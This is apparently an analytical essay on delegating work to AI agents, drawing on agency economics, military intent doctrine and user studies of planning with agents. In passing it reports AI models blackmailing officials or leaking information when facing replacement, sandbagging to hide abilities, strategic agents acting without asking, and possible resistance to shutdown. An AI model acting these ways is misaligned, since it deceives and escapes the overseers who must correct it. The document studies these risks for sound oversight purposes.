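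The analogy is inexact because the seller hides the defect before the sale and an employee shirks after being hired, but it isn't clear when a person and a language model enter into a contract. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating the model's public release as the start of the contract. Many developers keep testing and retraining a model after release, so it may have reason to influence what they believe about it at any time.

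Rauba and colleagues, who report no experiments of their own, point to tests in which AI models facing replacement or a conflict over goals sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors. Researchers designed these simulations to create such conflicts, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary work.

They also argue that AI agents can be treated as rational because developers train them to optimise objective functions. This is the weakest part of the argument. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, but the resulting model need not pursue the score, or any other goal, consistently across situations. An agent may mislead a manager on one project because of a habit it picked up in training, then report honestly on the next, with no stable interest that a contract could address.

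Researchers worry about sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test. If developers restrict or retrain systems that show a certain ability, a system that aims to avoid this has the same reason to hide the ability as the Soviet factory manager had to hide his spare capacity.

### What economic models leave out

Economists have studied agency problems for decades, but it is less clear how much their results tell us about AI. Carlier and Davidson examined this question in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, after the economist Robin Hanson argued that the literature counted against one scenario of AI catastrophe. Hanson thought the scenario required AI agents to extract enormous agency rents, which are gains an agent makes at the principal's expense by knowing more or acting unobserved. Agency rents in economic models are typically modest.

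Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed the scenario, replied that it needed only ordinary rents. The danger would come later, from what AI systems did with the influence they had accumulated. Carlier and Davidson agree and say that agency models can help estimate the rents but not what the agents would do with them.

Of the broader problems they found, the most relevant to planning is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she doesn't know which one it chose. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI system that a principal rewards for reducing carbon dioxide. He replied that she might think capturing the gas was the only way to do it. If the system knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but kill everyone, her reward gives it an incentive to cause that reaction. Economists rarely model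 this because the result follows immediately from assuming that the agent knows of an action the principal doesn't, so the lack of such models isn't evidence that it can't happen.

The models also rarely include an agent that reasons better than the principal. Carlier and Davidson searched widely and consulted several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Conclusions also often depend on small details of a model, so a result about factory managers may not apply to coding agents. For the same reason, the general lesson that conflict makes talk less precise is much safer than any specific number, including the cutoff of 0.3 in the consultant example.

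Most agency models assume that a court or some other institution can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable for AI systems about as capable as people, partly because people would soon notice unenforceable contracts and stop using the systems. It seems too optimistic to expect people to notice soon, since the agency problem arises because principals can't see everything their agents do.

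### Why pay and penalties transfer poorly

Carlier and Davidson are not very worried that AI systems receive no wages, because a principal-agent model could replace the wage with something the system cares about, such as computing power. Kolt (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives do not carry over to AI systems so easily.

A bonus, like the car owner's contract with the mechanic, works because the person who earns it wants money. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage he shirks, and the owner expects a profit of $1,000. If she pays him a $100 bonus for finding gold, he works hard, and her expected profit rises to about $1,433. An AI agent doesn't want money by default. Developers could try to make it want some, but that would create the conflict the bonus was supposed to solve because,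 as Kolt notes, an agent that cared about its own wealth would have a reason to favour itself over its principal.

Penalties such as fines and prison sentences have the same problem, because they don't deter a system that doesn't value money or freedom. If developers made a system value its freedom, it might resist being switched off. The principal can still stop using the agent, but this can be expensive for a business that depends on it.

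Of these two views, Kolt's seems closer to the truth for today's coding agents. Computing power would work as a wage only if the agent had lasting purposes of its own to spend it on. Rewarding a model during training changes what it tends to do but doesn't create a bargain that it will honour later. Rauba and colleagues themselves observe that training rewards have not stopped models from developing goals such as self-preservation. They propose alternatives including audits, reputation systems and tournaments, but most of these would also require the agent to have something it wants to gain or keep.

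Economists' tools for principals include rules about payments and limits on which outcomes are possible. The limits transfer more easily to AI agents because a principal can set them without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a manager can give her coding agent a copy of the database instead of the original.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents cause harm when they lack motivation to serve the principal, while AI agents often lack competence, as when a customer-service agent gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar case. This would favour joint planning, because discussion can correct ignorance more easily than disloyalty. But incompetence and disloyalty are not always easy to tell apart. In the security exercises described earlier, Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, yet one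 model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, and greater competence would not obviously have stopped it.

Monitoring carries over to AI agents better than pay does, but it becomes expensive when agents work faster than people can follow. Principals can use other AI systems as monitors, but Kolt warns that these can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Monitoring only identifies problems, so the principal still needs a way to act on what she learns.

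### What a principal can check

If pay and penalties can't make an AI agent honest, the principal needs to know which of the agent's claims depend on its honesty. Economists separate information an agent can prove from information it can only assert. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions of research built on this difference. In one, agents can withhold information but can't lie about it, while in the other, which follows Crawford and Sobel, they can say anything.

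Suppose the consultant had records that proved the right length of the job, and the manager knew he could show them to her. If he didn't, she could assume that the right length was 0. He would therefore always prefer to show them, because even the exact truth would get him more work than silence. This is why proof reduces her loss to zero in the first table. The argument fails if she doesn't know that the records exist, which is often the case with execution detail.

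The plan for the contact manager contains both kinds of claim.

| The agent's claim | How the manager can check it | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The guest lists are free text | Look at a random sample of meetings | Very little |
| The calendar reads the table that the agent wants to rename | Rename the table in a test copy and open the calendar | Very little |
| Nothing else reads that table | Search the code and run tests | That no system outside the search depends on it |
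| Matching guests by hand will take two weeks | Time the work on a sample she chooses | That the remaining guests are similar |
| No automatic method can match the guests | Ask a separate agent to try | That neither agent missed or concealed a method |
| This is the best plan available | Ask for the alternatives and compare them | That the list contains the good ones |
| The agent will follow the plan | Nothing, until the work begins | The agent's future behaviour |

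A principal can check an agent's claim that something exists much more easily than a claim that nothing else does. One example proves that a calendar app reads a database table, but successful tests can't prove that changing the table will break nothing else. Claims about effort are even harder to check, because an agent that searched thoroughly and found nothing may write the same report as one that barely looked.

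What counts as proof also depends on what the manager can check. The agent can show her the line of code that reads the table, but if she can't read code, she has to take the agent's word for what the line does. The test copy is better evidence because she can see that the calendar has stopped working. She could also ask a programmer or a second AI system, but then she would be relying on their honesty and skill.

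The manager can get some of this evidence by using her right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where an uninformed principal approves the agent's project only after the agent has proved that it isn't one of the harmful ones. The manager could likewise refuse to let the agent rename anything until it has shown her a working calendar on the test copy. To do this, she needs to know which harm to ask about, but not which method is best.

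When the principal can't check a claim, her best guide is the agent's interests. An agent that wants a larger job is more believable when it recommends a smaller one. This works better with the consultant than with an AI agent, because she knows that he gains from more work but may not know what, if anything, the AI agent gains.

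## When the work departs from the plan

The manager can't check in advance whether the agent will follow the plan, and sometimes she shouldn't want it to. A plan depends on what the two of them knew when they made it, and the agent learns more as soon as it starts work.

### Why plans have gaps

A buyer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The agreement states no exceptions, but neither of them means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to explain why contracts are usually incomplete, meaning that they don't settle what should happen in every situation.

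Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, and it takes time to write down even what they do foresee. They leave out some conditions because no court could verify them. A party that notices a gap may also keep quiet, because raising it would reveal something that weakens its position. Parties leave other gaps deliberately, since they may do better to sign an incomplete contract now and renegotiate later if they expect to know more by then.

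Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same limits when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour. The formula may give the right score in every situation the designer thought of and the wrong score elsewhere. They call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that if she broke one, she might have to pay for it, damage her reputation or feel guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten conditions implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need a way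 to consult the laws and customs that people use to fill these gaps. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, for example, delivering them quickly matters more than protecting the vase.

Part of this problem has become easier since 2018, because language models have learned from their training text that they shouldn't break vases. The case of the medical boxes is still hard. General knowledge isn't enough for an agent to work out what these particular boxes are for, so somebody has to tell it.

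### A good rule that goes bad

Suppose the manager and the coding agent agree that the agent won't touch the old calendar's code until June, because the customer needs a working calendar until then. In March the agent finds a notice from the outside service that sends the calendar's meeting reminders. The service will stop supporting the calendar's version on 30 April, so the reminders will stop if the agent leaves the code alone.

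The customer still needs a working calendar until June, but following the rule meant to protect the calendar will now break it. An agent that knows only the rule will probably obey it anyway, while one that also knows the reason for it can see that the rule has to change.

That doesn't settle whether the agent should change the code itself. The manager may know that the customer never uses the reminders, or that the lawyers have to approve any new supplier.

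### Commander's intent and the back-brief

The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), assumes that no plan can cover every possibility and that most plans must change quickly once an operation begins. Orders therefore include the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. If the plan fails, subordinates can work toward that result without waiting for new orders, but they may improvise only in ways that serve the intent. The manual recommends keeping the statement to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember.

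Commanders find it difficult to explain the purpose of their orders. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point and wrote *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000) with David Woods, describes a brigade commander who was proud of his intent statements. One of them consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify, he replied that if this battalion failed, another force would not get through. This answer was more useful than the statement because the battalion commander would still know what to protect if he could not carry out his instructions.

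A statement of intent passes only downward, so the subordinate also explains the order back before acting, usually twice. Straight after receiving the order, he tells the commander what he thinks the task is and why it matters, in what soldiers often call a confirmation brief. Once he has made his own plan, he explains in a back-brief how he will carry out the task. The exchange can change the order as well as correct the subordinate's understanding of it. Marine Corps University teaches that a commander can use the confirmation brief to find gaps in his plan and conflicts with his subordinates' plans. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on avoidable mistakes, describes hard questions at this stage as inconvenient but fixable. Problems are harder to fix at the rehearsal and harder still once the operation is under way.

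The Army manual includes an example from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman answered six days later and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. If Sherman had only repeated the order, Grant could not have told whether Sherman understood how the two campaigns fitted together.

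Similarly, a coding agent could repeat the rule about the calendar's code, add that the rule is there to keep the calendar working, and say that it will tell the manager about anything that threatens this. She can then check that it understands the reason as well as the rule.

### Did company commanders act as intended?

Shattuck tested how well a commander's intent guides subordinates when something unexpected happens. Four active-duty battalions took part, each with a battalion commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, and briefed them back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

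Shattuck then gave everyone two reports of how the battle was going. In one, the company could not carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, and they said what they would do. The battalion commander then saw their answers and judged whether they matched his own.

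Sixteen company commanders each received two reports, which made 32 cases. The battalion commanders counted 17 of them (53 percent) as matches. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the right action by luck. In another three, his decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander wanted, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, 11 cases (34 percent) matched.

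Company commanders who matched tended to work out where both sides' forces were, consult the statement of intent, and plan to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who didn't match generally ignored the statement. Some kept to their assigned task even when events elsewhere endangered the whole operation, and some refused to act until they had more information. A few disagreed with their commander about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. They had served under him for between a week and 21 months, and longer service didn't appear to help.

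The study is small, and it had no comparison group without statements of intent or back-briefs, so it can't show how much either helped. A mismatch also isn't always a mistake, since a company commander may have had a better idea than his superior. But the mismatches occurred even though these officers shared a profession and a doctrine, had two weeks to prepare, and had already explained their plans to their superiors. A manager shouldn't assume that a coding agent will handle surprises as she would just because it restated her plan correctly.

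Shattuck proposed that the commander and his subordinates separately reason aloud on video about three to five unexpected situations, then watch the recordings together and discuss where they differ. The manager could do something similar with less effort by asking the agent, before work begins, what it would do if an outside service shut down or if it finished two weeks early.

### Deciding in advance when the agent must ask

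An agent that understands the purpose still needs to know which changes it may make alone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes that the principal define a delegation envelope, a set of actions that she authorises beforehand. An action falls inside the envelope if it fits what the principal is asking for, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks when an action is at its edge. Outside the envelope, the agent passes the decision to somebody with the authority to make it, or does nothing.

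Their main example is an agent that must rebook an employee's trip because a supplier has moved a meeting. The agent may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the new fare is no more than 200 above the old one. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. The individual fares below are invented.

| What the agent finds | What it does |
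|---|---|
| A domestic flight in the same cabin for 120 more | Holds the fare and drafts a message |
| The same flight for 195 more | Asks |
| The same flight for 260 more | Passes the decision up |
| An international flight for 50 more | Passes the decision up |
| A domestic flight for 120 more, at a price from an hour ago | Looks up the price again |
| No time for the new meeting | Asks |

The second row doesn't quite fit their formal rule, under which 195 is inside the limit. They say that the agent should ask about a fare near the cap, and a second version of the envelope suggests why. In that version, the agent acts only if the probability that all four conditions hold is high enough, and the required probability rises with the harm the action could do. If the agent is 95 percent sure of each condition, independently of the others, it is only about 81 percent sure of all four. That might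 be enough to hold a fare, which it can release, but not to buy a ticket.

Permitted actions can also add up to something the principal would forbid. Five changes in a week at 180 each would be allowed individually, but together they would cost 900. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on whole sequences of actions, such as a rule that nobody may both draft and approve the same payment.

In the calendar example, the manager's envelope might let the agent change anything on a test copy but nothing on the live system. The agent could then build and test a new reminder service the day it found the notice and ask her before installing it, so she would keep the final decision without losing time.

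An envelope is still an incomplete contract, because the principal writes it before knowing what will happen. Suppose the agent reads an email in which the large customer cancels its contract. The agent could keep building the contact manager on the test copy without breaking any limit, although the reason for the project is gone. The first of the four conditions would cover this only if the manager had included the customer in her description of the task. So the agent also needs a rule to stop and reopen the plan when the plan's purpose, or a fact it depends on, no longer holds.

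Armesto and Kolb have not tested any of this, and both are executives at a company that builds software along these lines. They do propose sensible tests, which would count both the unauthorised actions an agent takes and the needless questions it asks. Both counts are needed because an agent that asks about everything would take no unauthorised actions but would be useless.

### Envelopes compared with fixed checkpoints

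The usual alternative is a list of fixed points at which the agent stops for review. Suppose the manager reviews the work every Friday.

| Event | With an envelope only | With Friday reviews only |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday the agent wants to change the live calendar | It asks on Monday | It may make the change four days before she looks |
| Forty permitted changes gradually slow the calendar down | Nothing prompts a question | She can notice on Friday |
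| The agent wrongly thinks an action is permitted | Nothing prompts a question | She can find out on Friday, perhaps too late |
| The week goes as planned | She loses no time | She spends time on a review she didn't need |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that rigid checks suit stable conditions, while uncertain work needs people to step in when issues arise. Observers of U.S. Army training similarly criticise units that keep to a fixed schedule of meetings and reports while the battle changes around them. But an envelope relies on the agent to notice when it has reached the limits, and Cognition found that a small model was poor at judging when to ask. Fixed reviews can catch some of what the agent misses, so envelopes and fixed reviews work better together.

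The agent also doesn't have to raise every problem at once. In a theoretical paper, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) argues that an assistant must decide whether to act, ask, keep watching, postpone or stay silent. In one example, an assistant receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours, and a burst of family messages about a school event. It should raise the warning first, hold the alert until there is a pause, and summarise the messages later, unless one of them reports that a child has been hurt. By the same reasoning, the agent can wait until Friday to pass on a notice about a 30 April shutdown if the notice arrives in March, but not if it arrives on 29 April.

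### Subordinates who don't object

Neither method works if the agent notices a problem and says nothing. Aviation researchers use the term authority gradient for a difference in rank, experience or ability that is large enough to obstruct communication. The senior person may leave something out of the instructions because they assume the junior one knows it. The junior person may also see a mistake and not mention it, like a first officer who notices that the captain has set the wrong altitude and supposes he must have a reason.

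Tomašev and colleagues expect similar failures with AI agents, because models tend to follow instructions and to agree with whoever gives them. They also borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. A wide zone is more dangerous in a long chain. If the manager tells an orchestrator to leave the calendar alone and the orchestrator passes this on, a subagent that reads the shutdown notice may treat it as irrelevant to its task. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. They don't report testing how to train agents to do this, and an agent that questioned too much would bring back the problem of needless requests.

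The principal can lower the authority gradient through the questions she asks. An agreeable agent can just say yes if she asks whether everything is on track, but it has to look for something if she asks what it found this week that the plan doesn't account for. In the hidden-profile tests, groups of models also did better when a procedure required each agent to give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

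A principal can judge an agent better by what it asks about than by how often it asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a willingness to seek human input might show whether an AI system shares its principal's aims, because a system that shares them loses less when she overrules it. But they point out that a strategic system could ask about actions on which it already agrees with her and take the others without asking.

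### Changing a delegation midway

Some surprises call for a different agent or a different division of the work. Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make a principal reconsider. External events include a new goal, a supplier outage, a more urgent task or a security alert. The agent may also work too slowly, exceed its budget, produce something that fails a check or stop responding.

In their scheme, the response to a failed subtask depends mainly on whether the harm can be undone. If the effects are reversible, the system may automatically hand the subtask to another agent. If the subtask is critical and its effects are irreversible, the system must stop it at once or call a person.

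Stopping can do harm too. If an agent is moving the customer's meetings to a new table and stops halfway because a check fails, half the meetings will be in the old table and half in the new one, and the calendar may not show either half properly. The plan for any step like this should therefore include a point the agent can safely return to.

Switching also adds work, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Suppose the agent needs ten more days to match guests by the agreed method and discovers another method that would take six. Switching saves a day if the agent must first spend three days redoing finished work, but loses a day if the redoing takes five. A system that reacts to every small difference could pass a task back and forth between two mediocre agents without finishing it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods between reassignments, or fees that rise with each one. Applying such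 limits to warnings would be a mistake, since an agent that had just raised a false alarm might then have to hold back a real one.

### How often to return to the plan

The Army manual describes shared understanding as "perishable", so the parties have to keep renewing it, and each renewal takes time. A simple model shows the tradeoff between the time spent on renewal and the harm from outdated understanding.

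Suppose a review costs $200 in time, something makes the plan wrong once every 20 working days on average, and each day of work on a wrong plan wastes $500. If the manager and the agent review the plan every *T* days, a change goes unnoticed for an average of *T*/2 days. The average daily cost in dollars is

200/*T* + (1/20) × 500 × *T*/2.

This is lowest when *T* is four days. The last row of the table assumes the agent also notices four out of five changes and reports them immediately, and that each report prompts an extra review.

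| When they review the plan | Daily cost of reviews | Daily cost of a stale plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | $200 | $12.50 | $212.50 |
| Every 4 days | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Every 20 days | $10 | $250 | $260 |
| Every 9 days, and when the agent reports a change | $30 | $23 | $53 |

An agent that recognises four in five changes therefore roughly halves the cost. False alarms reduce the saving, and at $200 each, about one every four days would eliminate it.

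The model assumes that every review uncovers whatever has changed and that the agent's work is separate from everyone else's. The Army manual recommends tighter control when several units must coordinate closely, as in a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. Shattuck writes that in Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigades great independence, and one brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Several coding agents that each adapt sensibly to what they find may likewise end up with parts that don't fit together, so they need to compare plans more often than one agent working alone.

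The averages are also misleading for steps that nobody can undo. Immediately before the agent deletes the old meetings table in June, the manager and the agent should check that the customer has stopped using the calendar and that nothing else reads the table, even if the last review was only two days earlier.

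## What studies of people planning with AI agents found

Advocates of joint planning assume that people and agents can tell each other what they are missing. A direct test would compare people who plan with an agent to people who only give it an instruction, and measure which group's understanding of the task ends up closer to the agent's. Researchers came close to this test in four recent studies, but none ran it.

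*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 248 people used an AI assistant for everyday chores. The researchers varied whether people could edit the assistant's plan and whether they could step in while it worked. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people repaired faulty plans with two versions of a planning tool called AMBIPOM. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built at Microsoft Research that doesn't start work until the user accepts its plan. The researchers tested it with simulated users and then watched 12 real people use it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals wrote instructions for a project lasting several months, once for an AI and once for a colleague.

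| Study | Plan quality | Final results | Trust | Match between task models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Demartini and Gadiraju | Rated from 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes, compared with plan quality and results | No |
| He, Kim and colleagues | Scored from 0 to 3 | Yes | Questionnaires and observation | No, but users rated whether their edits did what they intended |
| Mozannar and colleagues | No | With simulated users only | Interviews | No |
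| Petridis and colleagues | No | No | Interviews | No |

### Editing good plans and bad ones

He, Demartini and Gadiraju set six chores in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each chore and turned each main step into a single action. The researchers picked the chores so that three plans were sound and three were flawed.

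Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Others could approve, correct or replace each action before moving on. Some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers rated every plan and checked whether the chore was done correctly.

| Chore | Plan rating before editing | Average rating after editing | Right result: no involvement | Editing only | Checking actions only | Both |
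|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

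Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. All three plans that were sound before editing got worse, and only the currency plan clearly improved. The overall differences in final results were not statistically significant, but people who could edit the alarm plan did significantly worse than people who couldn't.

The currency plan put two exchanges, buying euros and selling dollars, into one step, a flaw that a reader could have spotted. Since the assistant performed only one action per step, it made one exchange and skipped the other. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting steps. Even so, only 10 to 13 percent of the people who could edit the plan got both exchanges done. People who could only check actions never succeeded, because the software didn't let them add a missing step once the work had begun.

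The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but when the assistant carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. No one could have seen this error by reading the plan. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent, while editing the plan did not raise it.

It isn't clear why editing made good plans worse, but people may have removed details that the assistant needed. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, and some complained that the plans were far too detailed. They also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration when they edited plans.

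These results are evidence against having people proofread an agent's plan. They are weaker evidence about joint planning, because the participants had no private knowledge to contribute, unlike a product manager who knows about the ban on storing birthdays. The researchers took the chores from an existing set of test tasks, which already supplied details such as card numbers and the amounts to pay. Participants earned five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the money the assistant exchanged wasn't theirs. The assistant didn't ask them anything during planning or explain why it had chosen a step.

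He, Kim and colleagues gave people better tools for editing plans and found no improvement in the result. They used AMBIPOM, which draws a plan as boxes joined by arrows. Each box is a step for one of four specialised agents, and the arrows show which steps use the results of others. In the basic version, users could comment on the whole plan or change one box or arrow at a time. The fuller version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split boxes with help from a language model.

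Each of the 13 participants repaired four plans with each version. The questions had definite answers, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Participants answered 71 percent correctly with the basic version (37 of 52) and 63 percent with the fuller version (33 of 52). They found merging and splitting less tiring than editing box by box, but took slightly longer per question. The sample is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

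The plans were nearly perfect. The researchers gave each plan one point for each of three essential steps, and the average score was 2.90 with the basic version and 2.81 with the fuller one. About a third of the answers were still wrong, which a study that measured only the plans would have missed.

People told the planner what to change in 169 of their 178 comments and described what was wrong in only nine. A planner told to split a step can do that, but it can't suggest a better fix unless someone tells it what the problem is.

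He, Kim and colleagues also tested the planner without human participants, on 1,150 plans that they had deliberately broken. When a user comments on one part of a plan in AMBIPOM, the planner normally sees only that part and its connections to the rest, a limit the researchers set to keep irrelevant details from distracting it. On arithmetic problems, plans repaired this way gave the right answer 55 percent of the time. The figure rose to 66 percent when the planner could also read the rest of the plan, and to 84 percent when it could rewrite the whole plan.

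The gap was much wider than average when a step was missing, with the three figures at 13, 38 and 86 percent. Seeing the rest of the plan usually helped the planner, but it made the planner slightly worse at fixing a step assigned to the wrong agent, which is one of the simplest repairs (72 percent instead of 80).

### Accepting a plan without understanding it

Magentic-UI won't begin until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". This ensures that the user has agreed to the plan, but not that they have read or understood it.

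Suppose the coding agent's plan for the contact app includes the step "add the standard contact fields." The manager accepts it, thinking of names, telephone numbers and email addresses. The agent will also add birthdays, which the lawyers forbid. If she had understood the plan, she could have predicted this and objected. Because she accepted it without understanding it, the agent now has her approval to add them.

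People in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment readily accepted plans. After the planning stage, He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked each participant whether carrying out the plan could give a correct result. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87 percent trusted the sound ones, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. (These figures combine the published results for each chore.) Letting people edit the plans made them less confident in them, but no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

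One weakness of these figures is that the researchers judged trust correct or mistaken solely by whether they had given the plan full marks. By that standard, people were wrong to trust the credit card plan, although the assistant usually got the right result from it, and right to trust the plan for Japan, although it failed 94 percent of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because it never worked unless somebody changed it. About 84 percent of the people who couldn't edit still trusted the plan.

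The three flawed plans were also for the three chores that people in a pilot test had considered riskiest. Risk might have made participants look harder at those chores, but the study's design makes it impossible to separate that effect from the effect of a bad plan.

Experience with automatic assistants didn't help much either. People who had more of it trusted this assistant more, and their trust matched its actual results slightly less well.

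AMBIPOM's users were more sceptical to begin with. They worked at an industrial research laboratory, and most of them used language models constantly. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the models' output at 3.6 and their habit of checking it at 5.3. Even so, over sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, they went from inspecting intermediate results carefully to accepting answers that looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, though growing trust in the tool may also have contributed.

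Some of Magentic-UI's users noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the assistant was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's own website, and decided to trust it. Another got five recipes out of six and called that good enough. This may have been reasonable, since little depended on a recipe. More worrying for oversight, one participant reported being "quite lenient on the plans" for lack of an exact mental model of the system, and so couldn't have known which parts of the plan to question.

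The plans may also have contained too little detail for anyone to learn much from them. In Mozannar and colleagues' automatic tests, the median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of tasks. Their example plan for a request to list recent research papers in a spreadsheet has one step to find the papers and one to make the file. A user who accepts this plan hasn't agreed to any rule about which papers count. Yet several participants already found the plans too wordy and complained that single steps contained several ideas, and adding more text would make those problems worse.

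Researchers could measure understanding by asking users to predict what the agent will do. After the manager accepts the plan, they could ask both her and the agent which fields the agent will add. If she leaves out birthdays and the agent includes them, they have interpreted the same wording differently. This test would apply Moorman and colleagues' measure of wrong expectations. Outside a laboratory, the manager could ask the agent such questions herself before pressing the button.

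### When the person has something to add

Mozannar and colleagues gave four reasons to expect joint planning to help. First, discussing a plan can expose an ambiguous request before the agent spends hours on the wrong task. Second, the user may know something about how to do the task. In their example, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Third, the user may be better at planning than the agent. Fourth, a user who knows the plan may not have to watch the agent so closely.

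They tested the first three loosely, with a second language model playing the user. The tasks came from GAIA, a collection of questions that have definite answers and may require searching the web, reading files or writing code. Magentic-UI's agents, which ran on GPT-4o, answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly on their own. They reached 42.6 percent with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and 51.9 percent with one that was no smarter than the agents but had a human-written solution for each question.

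Of the comparisons in these studies, the last comes closest to testing information asymmetry, because the user differed from the agents only in what it knew. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the 21.6-point gain came from planning. The simulated user commented on the plan, helped when the agents got stuck, and supplied its own answer in the 18 percent of tasks where they failed to produce one. The human-written solutions often contained the correct answer, so these substitutions alone could explain as much as 18 points of the gain. The researchers had instructed the simulated user not to give answers away, but it did so in 6 percent of the tasks that the agents answered themselves.

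Mozannar and colleagues regard the figures as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in whenever they like. That seems too optimistic, because participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment could change a plan whenever they liked and often made good plans worse.

The lead agent in the test also rarely asked for help when it should have. Its designers had told it to do its best with the other agents before turning to the user. With the knowledgeable simulated user available, it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks, although 48 percent ended with a wrong answer, so the system failed without asking in at least 38 percent. With the smarter user, it did so in at least 53 percent. An agent that asks only when it is stuck won't ask when it is wrong but confident in its answer. Cognition's small model had similar trouble knowing when to ask.

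Real users had private knowledge. Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people an hour with Magentic-UI and three tasks to run at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family of four money. Participants often edited the plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Most of those who commented on editing found it easy, and one said that correcting a plan was easier than writing one.

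Other knowledge came out only after planning. While looking up ticket prices, the assistant wrongly assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington State. Neither of them had mentioned where the participant lived during planning. The participant may not have known that residence affects the price, and the assistant didn't know the participant's residence but could have quickly asked.

Five of the 12 participants wanted the assistant to ask more questions when a request was vague. One said it should ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants. Two preferred several questions at once instead of one at a time. People were less patient with requests for permission. Half of them thought the assistant shouldn't need approval to put something in a shopping cart, though they wanted to approve payments. Some also found it excessive to have to approve a change to the plan that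 they had requested themselves.

Clarifying questions and permission requests both interrupt people, but an agent usually learns more from clarifying questions. Asking where a user lives gives the agent a fact it lacks, while a request to approve a shopping cart usually gets a yes that the agent could have predicted. An agent could therefore interrupt people less often and still learn more by replacing some permission requests with a smaller number of clarifying questions.

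### Specifying work that nobody has seen

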